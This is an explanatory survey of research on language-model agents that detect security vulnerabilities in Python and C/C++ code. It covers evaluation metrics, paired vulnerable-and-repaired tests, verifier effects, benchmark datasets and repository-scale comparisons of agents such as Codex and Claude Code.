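# How teams of language-model agents find security flaws in Python and C/C++ code, and how their findings are verified

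## What the agents look for and how their errors are counted

Language models can read source code and point to places where an attacker could make a program misbehave. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools, for example to search files or run code. Developers often combine agents into a team in which some look for flaws and others check the reports. Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software in 2024. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) searched more than 50,000 sources for evidence on such systems and concluded that by November 2026 agents had found and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

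A team can report a vulnerability that does not exist (a false positive) or fail to report one that does (a missed detection). Stricter checking tends to reduce false positives but increase missed detections, so a figure for one is of little use without the other.

### Two examples of a vulnerability

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US government's database of known flaws. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. A published vulnerability receives a CVE number so that people can refer to the same flaw in the same versions of a product. A CWE number identifies a type of weakness, which may occur in thousands of programs.

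Here is a weakness of a common type in Python:

```python
customer = input("Customer name: ")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The second line builds a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The programmer expects a name, and with an ordinary name the database returns that customer's orders. But the program pastes whatever the user types into the command, so someone who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can change what the command means, for instance to make the database return everybody's orders. This is called SQL injection. *CWE-89*, MITRE's entry for SQL injection in the public CWE list, lists reading and altering data, getting past a login and running system commands among the possible consequences. The documentation for Python's built-in database module recommends using a placeholder. The query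 text contains a question mark where the name belongs, and the program passes the name separately, so the database treats it as data whatever characters it contains.

The C example is shorter:

```c
int readings[3];
readings[3] = 40;
```

C numbers the elements of an array from zero, so an array of three has elements 0, 1 and 2. The second line writes to a fourth position, outside the array. Python stops with an error at the equivalent line, but C normally doesn't check, so the value can overwrite whatever is next in memory. According to MITRE's *CWE-787*, an out-of-bounds write can crash the program or leave it in an unexpected state, and in some cases it lets an attacker run their own code. Anybody who knows C can see the mistake in these two lines, but in a large program the position often depends on a length that another function calculated or that came from a file. A reader then has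 to trace that length back to its source to see that it can be too large.

### From candidate to decision

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers, some of which use the word for a single model with tools and others for systems with separate planners, executors and critics. It defines an agent by a loop in which the model observes the current state of the task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a scanner, carries it out, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Without this loop, a language model answers one prompt once. In a team, the agents exchange messages, share a memory or delegate parts of the task to one another. Developers may also build a team from one model by calling it several times with different instructions.

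A finder is an agent that proposes possible vulnerabilities, which are called candidates until something confirms them. A verifier, which can be another agent, an ordinary program or a test that runs the code, selects which candidates to keep. Lbath and colleagues define discovery as taking a codebase and returning candidate weaknesses with their locations. They define validation as taking one candidate and returning a verdict and, if the flaw is real, a proof that someone can trigger it.

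Suppose a finder reads the database program above and notices that it builds a query from user input. The finder submits a candidate that gives the file and line, the type (CWE-89) and a short account of how the user's text gets into the command. The verifier must check whether that account is correct. It might trace the variable back to the line that reads the input and look for anything in between that restricts it, or run the program with a harmless test input to see whether the query's structure changes. Here nothing restricts the input, so the verifier should keep the candidate, and the team passes it on to the program's maintainers.

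In another program the same suspicious line might be safe, because the name can only come from a fixed list that the programmer wrote. If the verifier keeps that candidate too, the maintainers waste time on a false alarm. If the verifier rejects a real vulnerability, the team is counted as having missed it, even though one of its agents found it, because the flaw stays in the program just as if no agent had proposed it.

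### The metrics

Many test sets divide programs into functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program, and give each function a label, vulnerable or safe. Comparing a detector's answers with the labels yields four counts. In the usual convention, which *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* also follows, a true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the detector flags and a false positive (FP) is a safe function that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a safe function that it clears, and a false negative (FN), or missed detection, is a vulnerable function that it clears. The common metrics all combine these counts:

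- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the detector reports.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are real.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe functions that it wrongly flags.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all functions that it gets right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.
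- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC measures the correlation between the answers and the labels. It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to +1, when every answer is right, and guessing by coin toss scores 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over F1 and accuracy because a detector must do well on all four counts to get a high MCC, whereas F1 ignores true negatives.

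In a real program, maintainers can measure a system's precision by checking every report they receive, but nobody can measure its recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems by precision and record recall separately where a source gives it. A system with high precision may still miss many flaws, since a team of agents can reach high precision by reporting only its most likely candidates.

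### Why rare vulnerabilities lower precision

If 10 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a finder with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 9 of them and misses 1. It also flags 10% of the 990 safe functions, producing 99 false reports. Only 9 of its 108 reports are real, so its precision is 8.3%.

The same finder would have a much higher precision, 90%, on a balanced test set of 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, where it would produce 450 true and 50 false reports. If v is the share of functions that are vulnerable, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then precision = vR / (vR + (1 − v)F), and when v is small, most reports are false. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) assembled 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, about 33 benign ones for each vulnerable one. At that ratio, the finder's precision would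 be about 22%. They drew their functions from commits (recorded code changes) that fixed security problems, so vulnerable functions are probably even rarer in ordinary code.

Accuracy hides these errors. The finder classifies 900 of the 1,000 functions correctly, but a program that always answers "safe" classifies 990 correctly and finds no flaws. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports that a real detector, ReVeal, had an accuracy of 95% but a precision of 2% and a recall of 10%. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) recommends treating accuracy as the least suitable metric and choosing among the others by purpose: recall if only catching vulnerable code matters, precision if the flagged code should contain little safe code, and F1 for an overall view.

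Ding and colleagues also object to F1, because it merges both kinds of error into one penalty even though most code is safe and the practical difficulty is keeping false alarms down. They propose fixing a tolerable false positive rate, 0.5% in their experiments, and reporting the share of vulnerable functions the detector then misses. For the 990 safe functions above, that limit would allow about 5 false alarms, while the finder raises 99. CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model than today's, had an F1 of 63% on one dataset but missed 82% of the vulnerable functions at the 0.5% limit. The measure requires a detector with an adjustable threshold, which an agent that returns a written verdict often lacks.

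### The paired test

A security repair may add one check or enlarge one buffer and leave the rest of the function unchanged. A detector that relies on what risky code generally looks like will rate both versions equally suspicious. To test for this, Ding and colleagues matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, kept the pairs that shared at least 80% of their text, and counted a pair as correct only if the detector flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one.

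Each pair has four possible outcomes. In the table, 1 marks a flagged function and 0 a cleared one, with the vulnerable version first, as in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025). The last column shows how often each outcome would occur for a detector that ignores the code and flags any function with a fixed probability p.

| Outcome | Answers | Share of pairs when flagging at random |
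|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | (1, 1) | p² |
| Both cleared | (0, 0) | (1 − p)² |
| Reversed | (0, 1) | p(1 − p) |

A detector that flags every function has p = 1 and a recall of 100%. On a set where half the functions are vulnerable, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.67, which looks respectable next to published scores, yet it gets no pair right. The MCC also reveals the problem, because the formula gives zero divided by zero in this case, and Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is the sensible value. Unlike the MCC, the pair results also show whether a detector fails by flagging both versions, clearing both or swapping their labels.

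In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) calculated the random case in the table and compared 68 language models with it on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 81.9% of pairs, got 11.1% right and reversed 1.9%, so it flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the repaired ones. Its F1 of 0.672 was the highest of the seven models tested through commercial interfaces. Grok 4.3 had nearly the same F1, 0.667, but got more than twice as many pairs right, 25.4%. Across seven models and six test sets, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) and hardly at all with the share it got right (0.16).

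Random flagging at p = 0.5 gets a quarter of pairs right, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. The result averages zero for any detector that flags at random, whatever its p, and they could not distinguish the results of 37 of the 68 models from zero. These models saw one function at a time and had no tools, and some pairs cannot be decided from the function alone, so the scores do not carry over to agents that can open other files. A false positive rate from a paired test also should not be used in the precision formula above, because repaired functions are unusually hard cases and ordinary safe code should cause fewer false alarms.

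### What a verifier changes

If a verifier checks the finder's candidates in the 1,000-function example and keeps 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, then on average 8.1 of the 9 true candidates and 9.9 of the 99 false ones remain.

| | Finder alone | Finder and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 9 | 8.1 |
| False reports | 99 | 9.9 |
| Missed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1.9 |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
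| Precision | 8.3% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| MCC | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The finder's output contains one true candidate for every eleven false ones. The verifier is nine times as likely to keep a true candidate as a false one, so it keeps nine true candidates for every eleven false ones, and 45% of the remaining reports are true. The maintainers have 18 reports to read instead of 108. But the expected number of missed vulnerabilities rises from 1 to 1.9, and no verifier of this kind can bring it below 1, because it only checks what the finder proposes. Whether the verifier is worth using depends on how much a missed flaw matters compared with an hour spent on a false report.

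The arithmetic holds only if the verifier rejects 90% of these false candidates. They may be harder to reject than a random sample of safe code, because one language model has already flagged each of them as vulnerable, and a verifier that uses the same model, or a similar one, may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. If it kept half of the false candidates, 49.5 would remain and the precision would be 14%.

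In the paired tests, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a function the same answer more often than they would have if the answers were independent, so the verdict depended on the text that both versions share. These tests compared one model's answers on two versions of a function, whereas a finder and a verifier read the same version. Still, the result suggests that a second reading may repeat the first mistake. A real verifier can therefore help less than the table suggests, and developers have to test it on the candidates that their own finder produces.

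## How detection differs between Python and C/C++

C and C++ leave memory management largely to the programmer, so many of their flaws are memory errors, such as the out-of-bounds write shown above, using memory the program has already released (use-after-free), or following a pointer that points nowhere (a null pointer dereference). Python manages memory automatically, and its flaws more often concern what a program does with outside data and what it lets users do. For example, a program might mix user input with the commands in a query, skip a permission check on a page, or load an untrusted file with a library function that can run code.

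Many Python packages also contain C or C++ code for speed, and web applications contain JavaScript. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages and Their Detection* covers 1,157 published vulnerabilities in Python packages, of which only 788 involved Python alone.

### Two flaws that span several functions

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in libgit2, a C library for the version-control system Git. When a function that reads data packets gets an empty one, it sets a pointer to null but still returns the code for success. The calling function receives that code, follows the pointer and crashes. The first function never follows the pointer, and the calling function would be correct if success always meant a valid pointer, so a detector has to compare what the first function returns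 with what the calling function assumes.

Quan and colleagues give the example of a helpdesk program that let users put web-page code into the title of a support ticket. The program stored the title and later displayed it to an administrator, whose browser ran the code. This type of flaw is called cross-site scripting. To find it, a detector has to follow the title from a web form, through a database, to a page that JavaScript builds. The developers repaired the function that displays the title, but they could instead have cleaned the title before storing it. Test sets that take their labels from repairs mark the function the developers changed as vulnerable, so similar flaws can have labels on very different code.

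The evidence differs too. The null pointer crashes the program, whereas the helpdesk keeps running normally during an attack. Sanitizers, which stop a C or C++ program when it misuses memory, don't detect the helpdesk attack.

### What each test set can show

Four test sets recur in this research, and none of them allows a direct comparison of the two languages.

| Test set | Code | Suited to | Main limit |
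|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Synthetic C/C++ and Java | Checking many known flaw types | Simple programs |
| PrimeVul | Functions from real C/C++ projects | Rare flaws and paired tests | Little code beyond the function |
| PyVul | Real Python packages | Whole projects and single functions | Some code in other languages |
| SecurityEval | 121 synthetic Python samples | Recall across many flaw types | No safe samples |

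Each flaw in Juliet was planted on purpose, so its labels are dependable. But *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that its examples lack the complexity of real software. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds that modern systems often score near the maximum on artificial sets, which then no longer separate good detectors from mediocre ones. A low score on Juliet is therefore more informative than a high one.

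Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ code, from security fixes. It covers 140 CWE types, according to *AEGIS* (2026). Its training code is older than its test code, so a model cannot train on later versions of the test code. Its labelling rules favour clear cases, such as a fix that changed only one function. These rules exclude many wrong labels, but also many flaws that involve several functions.

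For PyVul, Quan and colleagues first labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable. When they checked a sample by hand, only 40.5% of these labels were correct, because developers often tidy unrelated code in the same commit. They then had GPT-4 read each change together with the vulnerability report and discard unrelated changes, which raised label accuracy to 94.2%. PrimeVul's rules reached only 70.6% on the same data. GPT-4 was also one of the models they later tested on PyVul, so it was tested on data it had helped filter.

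*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) describes SecurityEval as having 121 samples across 69 CWE types, an average of fewer than two per type. Because none of the samples are safe, the benchmark measures only recall, and a detector that flags everything scores 100%.

### CodeQL and Bandit on real Python flaws

Static analysers use fixed rules to look for flaws without running the program. CodeQL turns source code into a database and can follow data between functions, while Bandit matches suspicious patterns in Python syntax and does not follow data. For the six most frequent flaw types among the Python-only cases, Quan and colleagues ran both tools on the package versions from just before each repair. They then read the warnings of the matching type to see whether any described the known flaw.

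| Flaw type | Found by CodeQL | Found by Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 5 of 73 | 8 of 73 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 2 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| SQL injection | 1 of 29 | 2 of 29 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 0 of 23 | Not targeted |
| Total | 23 of 212 (10.8%) | 10 of 189 (5.3%) |

Neither tool targets the sixth type, race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. When these are included, recall across all 244 flaws falls to 9.4% for CodeQL and 4.1% for Bandit. Bandit produced 323,023 warnings on 189 packages, about 1,700 per package, and CodeQL produced 6,078 on 212 packages.

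CodeQL misses some flaws because its rules do not fit real cases. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request. CodeQL looks for projects that have switched off their web framework's protection altogether, but in the reported cases the protection was usually on and failed to cover certain requests. In 16 of the 23 cases, the program changed its database in response to a type of request meant only for viewing data.

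The two recall figures do not generalize beyond PyVul. In *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026), CodeQL had 39% recall and 67% precision on other Python code. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025), Bandit flagged 186 of 190 Python functions that might allow command injection, so it missed few vulnerable functions but ruled out almost no safe ones. The PyVul figures also do not show that Python is harder than C for CodeQL, because the experiment included no comparable test on C code.

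### PrimeVul since 2024

In 2024, Ding and colleagues reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul, an older set of C and C++ functions, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. Both datasets come from open-source projects, although Rajan at one point describes the drop as a fall from synthetic to realistic data. PrimeVul has stricter labels, fewer duplicates and a split by date. The result exposed a weakness in the test data for C and C++, and is not evidence of how C compares with Python.

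PrimeVul's 3% is not directly comparable with the F1 scores on PyVul, where GPT-4 scored 44.3% and the open model CodeQwen1.5 scored 61.8%, because the two test sets have different proportions of vulnerable functions. The PyVul test was balanced, so flagging every function in it would give an F1 of 66.7%. In PrimeVul, safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones. The finder from the earlier example would have an F1 of 90% on a balanced set but about 35% at PrimeVul's ratio.

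More recent studies often use PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 200 of these pairs to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. The models got between 7% and 18% of the pairs right, and Grok 4.3 scored highest.

Despite these low scores, two experiments suggest that the function alone gives models useful information, some of which their written verdicts fail to use. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. On pairs of similar length from several datasets, the probe gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 78% of cases. Across their 1,000 test pairs, the written verdicts of the six models they probed did so in only 50 to 57% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking two versions is easier than judging one by itself, but *Reva* (2026) reports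 that a probe on a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged about 66% of single PrimeVul functions correctly in cross-validation, which tests on data held back from training.

### One experiment with all three languages

Lira and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the languages. They selected 509 vulnerabilities from ReposVul, a collection of repaired flaws in C, C++ and Python projects, and gave the vulnerable functions to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompt asked for an explanation followed by a 1 for vulnerable or a 0 for safe. The models saw each function alone, then with the functions it calls (callees), and then with the functions that call it (callers), where these were available. They had no tools and answered each prompt once.

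The table gives the share of functions that each model flagged. The last row gives the largest number of functions behind each column.

| Model | C, alone | Python, alone | C, callees | Python, callees | C, callers | Python, callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4% | 94.7% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 96.8% | 95.5% |
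| GPT-5 Mini | 90.5% | 89.6% | 84.3% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 72.7% | 51.0% | 74.1% | 68.8% | 70.4% |
| Functions | 356 | 77 | 204 | 27 | 189 | 27 |

C has a higher detection rate than Python in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the other two, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged a larger share of the Python functions when it also saw callees or callers. C++ had the highest rate of the three languages when the models saw only the function. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 16 of the 18 C++ functions, and the other models flagged all 18. Lira and colleagues left C++ out of their statistical analysis because the sample was so small, with no more than 6 functions with callees and 5 with callers.

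The Python sample is also small. When the models saw only the function, each would have matched or passed its C result by flagging one to four more Python functions. Missing answers affect the comparison about as much. The researchers excluded replies in the wrong format, and Gemini 3 Flash has results for only 316 of the 356 C functions. Counting every missing answer as a missed flaw reverses the order of the languages for two of the four models. Gemini's recall becomes 88% for C and 92% for Python, and GPT-5 Mini's becomes 88% for C and 90% for Python.

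A more serious problem is that every function in the test was vulnerable. No false positive was possible, so precision is 1, accuracy equals recall, and a program that always answers "vulnerable" would get a perfect score on every metric. GPT-5.2, which flagged most functions in the earlier paired tests whether or not they had been repaired, would have scored very well here. The figures measure how often each model flags vulnerable code in each language, but not whether it can tell that code from safe code.

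The models' explanations offer some evidence that they did more than flag everything. One evaluator graded each model's explanations for 251 functions. Full marks required the right flaw type, location and cause, plus a way to exploit or repair the flaw, and Claude Haiku 4.5 received full marks for 93.6% of the functions. Its explanations were correct for 62 of 63 Python functions and 166 of 173 C functions, while the other three models had slightly better average marks for correctness in C. However, the models may have read about these published flaws during training, and nobody asked them about the repaired versions.

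The lack of safe functions in the test also makes the results on context hard to interpret. When Lira and colleagues compared answers about the same functions, adding callees reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's recall from 73.8% to 54.0%, and adding callers reduced GPT-5 Mini's from 87.8% to 77.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that extra context does not reliably help and nearly doubles the cost. But without safe functions in the test, a model that becomes more cautious about reporting flaws always scores lower, even if it would also have raised fewer false alarms.

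### Files with several flaws

Pushkar and colleagues tested whether models find all the flaws in a file or stop after the first few. They took 1,000 GitHub files in each of four languages and asked Qwen2.5-32B which of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types would fit each file. The same model then rewrote the files to contain one, three, five or nine of those types. The researchers asked five models to list the types present in each file. Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest overall, had the following recall:

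| Flaws per file | C | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 82.2% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 43.8% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 36.9% | 50.6% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 59.4% |

With one flaw per file, flaws were easiest to find in C and by far the hardest to find in Python. As the number of flaws per file grew, recall in C kept falling, while recall in Python fell and then rose above its starting point. GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models also found a larger share of the flaws in Python files with nine flaws than in those with three. At nine flaws, all four of these models had higher recall in Python than in C or C++. The published Python results for the fifth model, Mistral-3.2-24B, match its C results to the last digit, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they can't be used to check this pattern.

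The labels are weak because they record which flaws the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B to insert, and the study describes no step in which a person or a test confirmed that the flaws were there. If the model failed to insert a real flaw in a Python file, a detector that correctly ignored the change would lose recall. Qwen2.5-32B was also one of the five models tested, so it had to find flaws it had written. The researchers assumed that the original files were free of flaws and reported no results for them, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

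Pushkar and colleagues suggest that several Python flaws together may trigger stronger associations in a model. It is at least as likely that the flaw types in these files are easy to guess. Several of MITRE's 25 types are memory errors that hardly apply to Python, so a Python file with nine flaws must draw on a shorter list, and a model that names the usual Python types will often be right. In a follow-up, *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues warn that files with certain numbers of flaws contained too uniform a mix of types, which inflated the scores.

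The follow-up also contradicts the earlier Python figures. Gupta and colleagues report that when files contained nine flaws, every model gave a complete and correct list for fewer than 10% of the files in each language. In the December 2025 results, the four models with usable Python data did so for 12.5% to 18.9% of the Python files. Until someone resolves this conflict, the rise in Python recall is doubtful.

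### How context and scoring change the result

Sun and colleagues used 1,000 real vulnerabilities, mainly in C and C++, to examine the effects of context and scoring. For each one, a language model and a code-analysis tool traced the "root cause chain", the researchers' term for the statements without which the flaw could not occur and the conditions that connect them. In one example, a function returns a null pointer, a second function stores it in a variable, and a later line dereferences it. The researchers then collected the blocks of code that contain the chain. In 59.7% of the vulnerabilities, these blocks included code that the fix had not changed.

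In a random sample of 300, they compared this context with the repaired code blocks alone, running GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without extended reasoning. Where the two differed, the fuller context raised F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 points and the share of correct pairs by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

This seems to contradict the results of Lira and colleagues, but the two experiments added different code. Lira's team supplied direct callers or callees whether or not they were relevant to the flaw. In the null-pointer example, the vulnerable function has 67 direct callers and callees, only one of which matters. Sun and colleagues added only relevant code and also tested the repaired versions, so their scores reflect false alarms as well as missed flaws. However, they chose that code using the published report and the repair, which a detector searching for an unknown flaw would not have.

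Agents in this study were good at finding the context themselves. Restricting two agents to the relevant code, instead of giving them the whole repository, helped only slightly. In 100 cases with hand-checked chains, the unrestricted agents had looked at 95.6% of the key statements when they found the flaw and 87.2% when they missed it. Most misses therefore came after the agent had seen most of the evidence. Given the same context, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without extended reasoning had a share of correct pairs 15 points higher than the model alone, but agents built on GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 alone.

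The second question was what counts as finding a flaw. Simple scoring accepts a report on a vulnerable function even if it describes a different problem from the one the developers fixed. When people checked 400 reports, they agreed with this scoring on only 35% to 58% of them, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare each report with the root cause chain, which raised the agreement to between 66% and 78%. This method still misjudged at least one report in five, but it ranked the four models in the same order as the human judgements did. In yes-or-no tests such as Lira's, a right answer given for the wrong reason is caught only if somebody reads the explanation, and people read only a sample.

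Sun and colleagues also found that injection flaws usually need less context than use-after-free errors, because a single statement often reveals them. In Python packages, Quan and colleagues found that cross-site scripting, a form of injection, tends to pass through several functions and sometimes a database. Finding an injection flaw can therefore require reading more code in a Python web application than in a C program.

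### Whether one language is easier

The two experiments that ran the same models on all three languages produce four different orders.

| Experiment | Order by recall, highest first |
|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, function alone, all four models | C++, C, Python |
| Lira and colleagues, with callees, GPT-4.1 Mini | Python, C (too few C++ functions) |
| Pushkar and colleagues, one flaw, Llama-3.3-70B | C, C++, Python |
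| Pushkar and colleagues, nine flaws, Llama-3.3-70B | Python, C, C++ |

The best evidence for ranking the languages is that C comes ahead of Python in the simplest version of both experiments. But one experiment had no safe code and few Python functions, and in the other a model wrote the flaws and no check of them was recorded. The gap between C and Python was 43 points in Pushkar's single-flaw files, but only about 1 to 5 points for Lira's four models when they saw the function alone. The difference in data therefore matters far more than any language effect that both studies support. Evenly sized samples alone would not make a ranking reliable either. *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) used 38 vulnerable samples in Python, 44 in C and 36 in C++, so a single answer changes recall by more than two points.

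The type of flaw may explain differences in detection better than the language does. Quan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo separately on several flaw types from PyVul. Its F1 was 78.3% for out-of-bounds reads and 62.9% for cross-site scripting, even though it had fewer training examples of out-of-bounds reads (84 versus 232). They attribute the gap to memory errors having shorter paths and to developers repairing cross-site scripting in many places. However, the test for out-of-bounds reads had only 22 samples.

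*MulVuln* (2025), which presents a detector for several languages, reports more even results, with an F1 of 71.0% for out-of-bounds writes and 66.7% for SQL injection. Given the sample counts, these scores imply that the detector flagged 18 of the 19 safe samples for out-of-bounds writes and 18 of the 24 for SQL injection. Its F1 for out-of-bounds reads was 77.1%, the same as flagging every sample would produce. Because the detector flags nearly everything, its even results are weak evidence of which flaws are easier to detect.

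The choice of safe code can also change a score, even with the same model and language. When Quan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on PyVul with unrelated safe functions, its precision was 65.8%. With repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, precision was 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Recall was about a third in both cases. Models thus struggle to tell vulnerable code from its repair in PyVul as well as in the C and C++ pairs, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the languages.

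No published study appears to have run one agent team on both Python and C/C++ and reported its errors separately for each, so it is unknown whether a team's error rates in one language would hold in the other. Rajan tested a four-agent team on Python only, where it found 82.7% of PyVul's vulnerable samples but also flagged 85% of the repaired ones. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a comparison. It tested one specialised model on functions in Python, C/C++ and Java, but ran the agent built around that model only on C and Java projects.

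## False alarms, missed flaws and changing results in whole repositories

An agent that audits a whole repository has to choose which files to read. It may miss a flaw because it never opens the file that contains it, or report safe code as flawed because the check that makes it safe is in a file it didn't read. On a second scan, it may take a different route through the files and return different reports.

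### Known flaws in C/C++ and Java projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tools on whole projects: five specialised detectors that use language models, two general coding agents and four static analysers. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test covered 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ vulnerabilities were memory leaks (memory that a program reserves and never releases), use-after-free errors and null pointer dereferences. The Java vulnerabilities were path traversal, injection flaws and resource leaks.

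| | C/C++ recall | C/C++ precision | Java recall | Java precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 (60.0%) | 66 of 163 (40.5%) | 99 of 155 (63.9%) | 99 of 192 (51.6%) |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 (59.1%) | 65 of 244 (26.6%) | 127 of 155 (81.9%) | 127 of 382 (33.2%) |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 (13.6%) | 15 of 1,131 (1.3%) | 22 of 155 (14.2%) | 22 of 221 (10.0%) |

In C and C++, the two agents together made 131 of 220 possible detections, an average recall of 59.55%. They made 407 reports, so their precision was 32.19%. Both did best on memory leaks (68% for Codex, 80% for Claude Code) and worst on use-after-free errors (40% and 36%). Claude Code made 81 more reports than Codex in these languages but found one fewer flaw. Its extra reports were more useful in Java, where it found 28 more flaws than Codex.

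The precision figures are probably too low. Li and colleagues counted a report about a vulnerable file as false if it did not match the known flaw, although it might have described another real flaw. But the prompts specified the type of weakness, which makes the search easier than an open-ended audit. Each agent ran only once, so small differences between the two may be due to chance.

Two of the specialised detectors, RepoAudit and KNighter, work on C and C++. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found two of the 110 flaws and KNighter found none. Codex found 66 with the same model, so the detectors' fixed procedures must explain much of the gap.

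### Why the agents missed flaws

Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of each agent's misses to two causes. Sometimes the agent did not identify what a function does, for instance that it reserves memory. In other cases it identified the function's purpose but never examined the place where the program calls it incorrectly.

In one file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserves memory for a message by calling the project-specific function `nlmsg_new`, but on one path it returns without releasing that memory. Both agents ran text searches for functions that might reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one, so they had no reason to check whether the program released the message.

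To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the memory-leak experiment and gave the tools a list of the functions each project uses to reserve and release memory. Codex then found 45 of the 50 leaks, up from 34, Claude Code found 48, up from 40, and CodeQL found 28, up from 3. CodeQL applies fixed rules, so random variation between runs cannot explain its improvement. The agents could evidently analyse most of these leaks once they knew which functions to follow, but in an unfamiliar project somebody has to compile the list first.

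In their study of root cause chains, Sun and colleagues found that their agents had usually looked at most of the key statements even when they missed a flaw. The two results are compatible, because an agent can read a line without recognising what the function in it does. An agent can also know the right functions and still reason badly about them. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, Claude Code dismissed a real memory leak because the function releases the memory further down, but on the vulnerable path the function returns before it reaches that code.

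The flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files, in Java as well as in C and C++. Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, obtained a similar result by changing how much code a model sees. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on two C flaws that Anthropic had reported finding with its Claude Mythos model, running each test eight times. GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs when given the whole file from the FreeBSD operating system, and in all eight when given only the vulnerable function. Each run was a single prompt without tools, and giving the model only the vulnerable function told it where to look. The test included no safe functions, so it does not show how many false alarms models would raise when given one function at a time.

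### Why the agents raised false alarms

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, where nobody knew in advance which flaws existed.

| | Reports | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, C/C++ | 22 | 20 | 2 (9%) |
| Claude Code, C/C++ | 54 | 14 | 40 (74%) |
| Codex, Java | 22 | 15 | 7 (32%) |
| Claude Code, Java | 77 | 14 | 63 (82%) |

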